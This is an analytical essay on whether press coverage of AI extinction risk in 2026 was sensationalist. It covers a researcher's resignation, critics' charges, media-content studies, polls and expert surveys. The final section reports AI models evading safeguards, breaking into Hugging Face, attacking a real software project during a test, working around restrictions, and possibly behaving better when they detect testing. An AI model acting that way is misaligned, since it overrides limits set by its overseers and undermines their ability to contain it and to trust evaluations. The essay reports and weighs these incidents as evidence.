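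Lennard is more concerned with the issues that the extinction story pushes aside. She finds it suspicious that the executives called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She doesn't claim to know whether they are sincere, and says talk of existential risk is convenient for them either way. The weak point in her argument is the assumption that the two concerns compete for attention. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction, in which case each concern may strengthen the other.

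Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, engages most closely with the extinction argument itself. He expects superintelligence eventually, but he says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine, even one that wanted to take over, would kill every human being. He thinks a decade of extinction talk has mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

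Much of this overlaps with what accelerationists argue. Bode, like Ng, expects the alarm to produce protectionist AI laws. Marcus thinks the people sounding it have raised close to a billion dollars, roughly the figure Sacks uses. But accelerationists don't want regulators to interfere, whereas Bode's chief complaint is that American regulators no longer function. When President Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", Bode accused him of deliberately mixing up false doomsday talk with valid worries about pollution and labour.

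They also disagree about hype. Andreessen says AI will save a huge number of lives, and believing him takes at least as much faith in AI's power as believing Amodei's warnings. A consistent opponent of criti-hype would ask both men for evidence.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July had already put rogue AI in the news. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI's developers sincerely think it could "kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He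 also said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If he is right about that, newspapers have been printing milder views than these people hold.

Coxon had much better evidence for what his colleagues believed than for whether they were right. He was in a good position to know their views, and some of them confirmed his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reported. But Coxon's case that the belief is true consisted mostly of predictions. He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation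 sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Marcus thinks the media too rarely separate what Coxon could testify to from what was outside his expertise.

He was also more moderate than his first post suggests. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he called the labs' safety work inadequate, not fake. He told Axios the next day that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

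Coxon's career history was disputed. The political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", a remark that Osterhout quotes in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had spent four months at Anthropic, a figure Bode repeats with scorn. Marcus adds that Coxon had previously worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years, and suspects that an inaccurate AI-generated profile started some of the false claims. Four months is therefore right for Anthropic alone and about three years is right for the two companies together, but six weeks matches neither. Marcus also found no real evidence for a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative. Coxon later told Fox News that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China.

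### How the press presented him

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the following day and 169 million within a week. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million. News coverage probably sent some readers to Coxon's post, but he had addressed the public directly, without needing an editor to choose him. Lichtenberg compares the spread to an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence of whether the warning is true.

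Television and newspapers then covered Coxon. By Marcus's account, Anderson Cooper looked "pretty worried" on CNN as Coxon told him that humanity might not be here in five years. In the hostile description given by *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), the New York Times told listeners that Coxon was part of a whistleblower "rebellion" that would "change everything". CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* quoted him comparing AI development to "Terminator". Andreessen had joked that newspapers can't write about AI panic without mentioning that film, but here Coxon brought it up himself.

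The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) was also careless, though less so. It said Coxon was concerned about the pursuit of "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity", so readers couldn't tell whether the claim about existential risks was his opinion or an established fact.

Other outlets were less sympathetic. A reporter at Fortune (2026) began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* called Coxon a "doomsayer" in its title, though he told Axios that the word "doom" is "kind of silly". The Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers" in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026).

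The critics themselves sometimes misreported Coxon. Bode says he claimed that software could soon gain "full human-level awareness", and objects that no evidence supports this. The Coxon posts that news outlets quoted are about what AI systems will be able to do. He came closest to a claim about awareness when he told Axios that models know when they are being tested, but that is a claim about their behaviour and doesn't imply that they are conscious.

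### "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?"

The *All-In* hosts responded on 11 September with the episode of that name. Sacks said of Coxon's warning, "This is all just vibes," according to Columbia Journalism Review. Bode, who opposes nearly everything Sacks stands for, also called it "vibes". The criticism may be fair about extinction, but Coxon had also reported what people inside the companies believe, and Hubinger had confirmed that report under his own name two days before the episode.

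Sacks was also right to question the word "whistleblower". A whistleblower normally exposes hidden wrongdoing, and Coxon had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic trade away safety. The press made a well-placed employee with an alarming opinion sound like someone with secret documents.

The hosts also claimed that an organised "doomer" campaign was behind the uproar. They have their own political interests in AI policy. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reported that Sacks and his co-host David Friedberg sit on the president's science council, and that Sacks has endorsed a midterm election operation worth more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who favour tougher AI regulation.

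Some evidence of organisation appeared two weeks later, although Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside group. On 24 September, Pirate Wires published a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the Free Republic forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The post cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, had booked Coxon's interviews. One source added that the firm had booked Nate Soares, co-author of a bestseller on AI extinction, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) picked up the story at the conservative site RedState, but the 'receipts' were claims from anonymous sources.

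If the story is true, Coxon misled people about the help he had, and broadcasters should have told viewers who arranged the interviews. The hosts' suspicion of coordination would also be partly right, though they voiced it before this evidence came out. But a publicist can't have given Hubinger his beliefs, and people also hire publicists to promote true claims.

### Which charge the episode supports

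The charge of sensationalism has some support. Coxon and Hubinger supplied the most frightening words, but the press added the "whistleblower" label and often didn't ask how AI would kill everyone. Still, the coverage ranged from awe to open irritation, and media critics naturally picked out the worst examples.

The vested-interest charge doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested. He still owns OpenAI equity, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its value unless the theory of criti-hype is right. The charge fits the executives better. Bode says that Altman and Musk exploited the fear to call for a slowdown, and he observed later that month that nobody was slowing down. A company can profit from an alarm it didn't start, but neither Bode nor Lennard shows that these companies profited.

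The episode doesn't support the funding charge, because even if DEY. booked every interview, a publicist who gets a guest onto CNN isn't paying its reporters.

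## What the evidence says about coverage, public fear and the risk

Both sides mostly argue from memorable examples, most recently the Coxon interviews. A few credulous interviews can't show that the press as a whole spreads unwarranted fear. That claim is true only if AI news dwells on catastrophe, people get their fear from it, and the fear is mistaken.

### How much AI news is about catastrophe?

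Before ChatGPT, researchers studying AI coverage mostly found it friendly to business. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about the industry's products and announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a later review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found "largely positive evaluations" in most of them.

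Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) published the most direct count of extinction stories in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 168 news outlets in 27 countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the 16,312 articles that reported some harm and to sort the harms by type. Of those articles, 50.6% covered social harms such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal problems such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported harm, which is just under 1,200 articles, or about 3% of all the articles collected.

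The 3% figure is a rough estimate. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories, and paywalls blocked the researchers' access to many newspapers. Their count also doesn't separate articles that argue that the danger is real from articles that only quote someone about it. But even if the true figure were three times as high, more than 90% of AI news would be about something else.

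Right-wing outlets raised existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. In a companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers noticed that right-wing American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-wing ones wrote about unreliable systems. This is weak evidence, because their American sample included fewer than 500 articles from outlets rated clearly right-wing, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the alarm comes from journalists who dislike business.

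An article can also be gloomy without mentioning extinction. The largest study of tone is by Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a joint publication of the European Commission and the European Parliament's research service. They ran a sentiment classifier over 293,729 mainstream articles from January 2022 to July 2025. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and fewer than 30% of articles were negative. Many of the negative headlines were about start-ups going bust or failing to find investors, rather than fear of AI. The extinction statement isn't among the main topics that the software picked out for May and June 2023, when the statement came out. Those topics include Nvidia's share price and the Greek government's use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

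However, the researchers searched titles and opening lines for terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model", so they might have missed a story headlined "AI could wipe out humanity". They did find plenty of alarmism in a separate set of 4,813 articles from "unverified sources", outlets that fact-checkers or disinformation experts consider frequent spreaders of falsehoods. Some of those classifications are debatable, since one of the examples comes from The Nation, a long-established American magazine.

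Smaller counts also lean positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive, 5.1% negative and the rest neutral. For the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers read 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and coded 47% as positive and 21% as negative. But articles about what companies are doing with AI were always likely to be upbeat, and some other analyses of headlines have found a good deal of fear.

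Coverage of AI became more negative in 2026. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets published between January and June. She works for CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that advises public relations departments. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. People in the industry who feel that the press has turned against them therefore have evidence for it. Part of the change could come from the sample, since the 2025 study covered 37 countries and territories (CARMA, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*) and the 2026 study covered 45.

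Press coverage became gloomier, but not because it focused more on AI operating beyond human oversight. That was the leading risk in CARMA's sample in 2025, and the closest on its list to what "doomers" fear, but cybercrime and misinformation overtook it in 2026. Job losses were the biggest source of distrust in the coverage.

Sanchis also found that chief executives made up 30% of the commentators and other senior executives 25%, against 14% for academics and 3% for campaign groups and think tanks together. If donors paid to publicise the doomers' views, the money bought little coverage. The figures give more support to the vested-interest charge, because journalists do pass on what companies tell them. However, the articles that quoted chief executives were the most positive of all, so most of what the press passes on from them is optimistic.

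Tone scores miss some of what makes an article unsettling, so an article that a classifier marks as neutral could still frighten readers. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. The newspapers also treated AI's arrival as unavoidable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of big technology companies, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

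These counts all end before the autumn of 2026, so they don't show how the press behaved after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. To settle the question, researchers would need to take a random sample of articles and broadcasts from before and after that summer and record whether extinction was the main subject, who raised it, and whether anyone challenged it. They should also weight each item by its audience, because one interview on CNN may reach more people than a hundred articles in the trade press.

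### Does coverage cause the fear?

When Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Roytburg reported that Sacks took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

The comparison can't show this, because the pollsters asked people for their opinion of AI, not what they had read about it or who had paid for that coverage. China and the United States also differ in economic growth, censorship, trust in government and other ways that could affect how people feel about a new technology. The question was about benefits and harms in general, so an American who gave a pessimistic answer may have been thinking of her job or her electricity bill.

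Sacks could have used better evidence, from a comparison of public opinion with news coverage. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that, in a survey of 19 countries, people in Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea trusted AI the most and were the most excited about it, and their mood closely matched the optimistic tone of their domestic news. But newspapers may reflect their readers' mood as well as shape it, and a government that promotes AI can influence both.

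Changes over time, however, suggest that headlines don't largely determine how people feel about AI. Sanchis found that the share of people who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026, even though signs of trust in the coverage fell from 35% to 26%. She suspects that people increasingly judge AI by using it.

Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and a fellow at MIT, has a rival explanation for American pessimism. In a New York Times essay in June 2026, he cited a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries, in which people almost everywhere viewed AI more favourably than Americans did. He argued that if bad messaging were the cause, pessimism would vary with people's media consumption, education or politics, and it doesn't. He thinks pessimism depends on what happens to people who lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Everyone agrees that you hate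 AI*, reports Kedrosky's figures that unemployed workers receive roughly 67% of their previous wages in Norway, 66% in France and 60% in Germany. Americans who lose their jobs often lose their family's health insurance too.

This is a more plausible account of why people worry about their jobs, which isn't a fringe concern. On the day the essay appeared, the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of the American workforce over a decade, though he expects it to create more jobs in the end. But Kedrosky also compares countries, and some don't fit his theory. The 19-country survey put France among the anxious nations despite its generous benefits, while people in China are enthusiastic despite meagre unemployment benefits. His observation about media consumption is stronger because it compares people within the United States, but it doesn't rule out an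 effect of the news, since alarming stories also reach people who never read a newspaper.

His theory also doesn't explain fear of extinction, since unemployment insurance would do little to help against that. Polls often don't separate fear of job loss from fear of extinction. About half of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 22% of Gen Z told Gallup that they were excited, Axios reported in April 2026. Neither figure shows what people were concerned about. When CARMA gave 6,300 people in 19 countries a list of risks that didn't include extinction, 51% picked cybercrime as serious, 45% picked job losses and 40% picked AI beyond human oversight. Among people under 20, 63% picked job losses.

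In a 2025 YouGov poll, more than a third of respondents were concerned that AI would end human life on Earth, according to *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. But being concerned about something doesn't mean expecting it or thinking about it often. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job loss, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". The polls broadly support him, though they also show that many members of the public are concerned about extinction too.

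Support for regulation is even wider. In spring 2025, 80% of Americans told Gallup that they wanted rules for AI even if it developed more slowly. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found 86% in favour of making AI companies follow independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the summer's news raised support. The Gallup result shows that a large majority already wanted rules more than a year before Coxon resigned.

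Only an experiment can separate the effect of news from everything else, and the best so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online studies between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Participants saw five items about existential threats, five about present harms, five about benefits or, in the control group, none. They then rated what AI was capable of and, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

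The existential headlines made people slightly more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of AI doom distracts people from present harms, as Bender and other critics of the industry fear, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second study, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result, but the effect disappeared in the larger third study. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large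 Language Models* (2026) points out, this leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts regulators and funders, because they don't set priorities by briefly reading five headlines, as participants did before giving their ratings.

The experiment partly supports the accusation, since it shows that alarming news can increase people's alarm. But it measured their answers soon after they read the headlines, and nobody knows whether the effect fades within days or builds up over years of similar stories.

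Some campaigners doubt that warnings of extinction are effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI, concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings had not mobilised people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If a billion dollars has been spent on frightening Americans with extinction, they think a different message would have worked better.

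A proper test would follow the same people for a year or more, record the news they see, and ask them separately about jobs and extinction. Better still, researchers could give randomly chosen participants subscriptions to different outlets and compare their views months later. Polls with identical wording from before and after September 2026 would also help, although they couldn't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events.

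### Is the fear unwarranted?

LeCun has said that most AI researchers reject the extinction scenario. Whether surveys support him depends on what counts as rejecting it. The best-known figure, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median machine learning researcher in that survey saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The survey drew responses from 352 researchers, about a fifth of those invited.

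Grace ran a larger survey in 2023, and 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those invited. Their median estimate was again 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, but 10% when the question mentioned humans' inability to control AI. The second scenario is included in the first, so it can't be more probable. These aren't careful calculations, which fits Hinton's remark about wild guesses. The low response rates are another problem, because researchers who worry about extinction may be keener to answer questions about it.

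LeCun is right if he means that most researchers think extinction is unlikely. But putting the chance at 5% is hardly rejecting the risk, and a 5% chance of extinction would be ample reason for fear. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Their written answers differed widely. One thought the biggest danger was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible, while another wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!", which is close to LeCun's view.

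Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6%. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 would have had no reason to mention it, so these answers are weak evidence of what experts think about extinction. A survey that paid a random sample of researchers to reply and asked them all the same question would settle what the profession believes, but not whether it is right.

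Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is a better starting point for assessing the risk. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but the argument for worrying about it includes a smaller prediction that a capable system with a goal will sometimes pursue that goal by means its makers have forbidden. This prediction could have turned out to be false, and several reports from 2026 bear on it.

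The model that broke into Hugging Face evaded OpenAI's safeguards to do so. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported the same month that a Claude model had attacked a real software project during a test. The institute said no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the impact of its own cases minimal.

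These reports support the smaller prediction. They are also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, because the models looked for ways around restrictions. But the models were working on tasks that people had given them, and nothing in the reports shows that they had lasting aims of their own or the means to kill everyone.

LeCun mainly blames badly engineered sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to stop a program from doing damage outside. He told Fortune that they "were leaky and horribly designed". He considers the incidents "totally preventable" and thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. Constantin reported him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

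LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, and better ones would probably have prevented the damage, but a leaky sandbox doesn't explain why a model tried to get out. The model may have assumed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. The UK institute tested this by replaying its scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked no less often. His remark that the agents did as they were asked is also less comforting than he intends, because people who worry about extinction fear exactly this, a system that carries out its task by means nobody wanted. Their disagreement with him is over whether engineers can keep such systems contained as they become more capable.

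Researchers could test this by putting each new generation of models in well-sealed environments, with explicit prohibitions, and counting how often the models try to get around them. If attempts became rarer as the models became more capable, LeCun's confidence would look justified. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often mentioned that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't detect a test.
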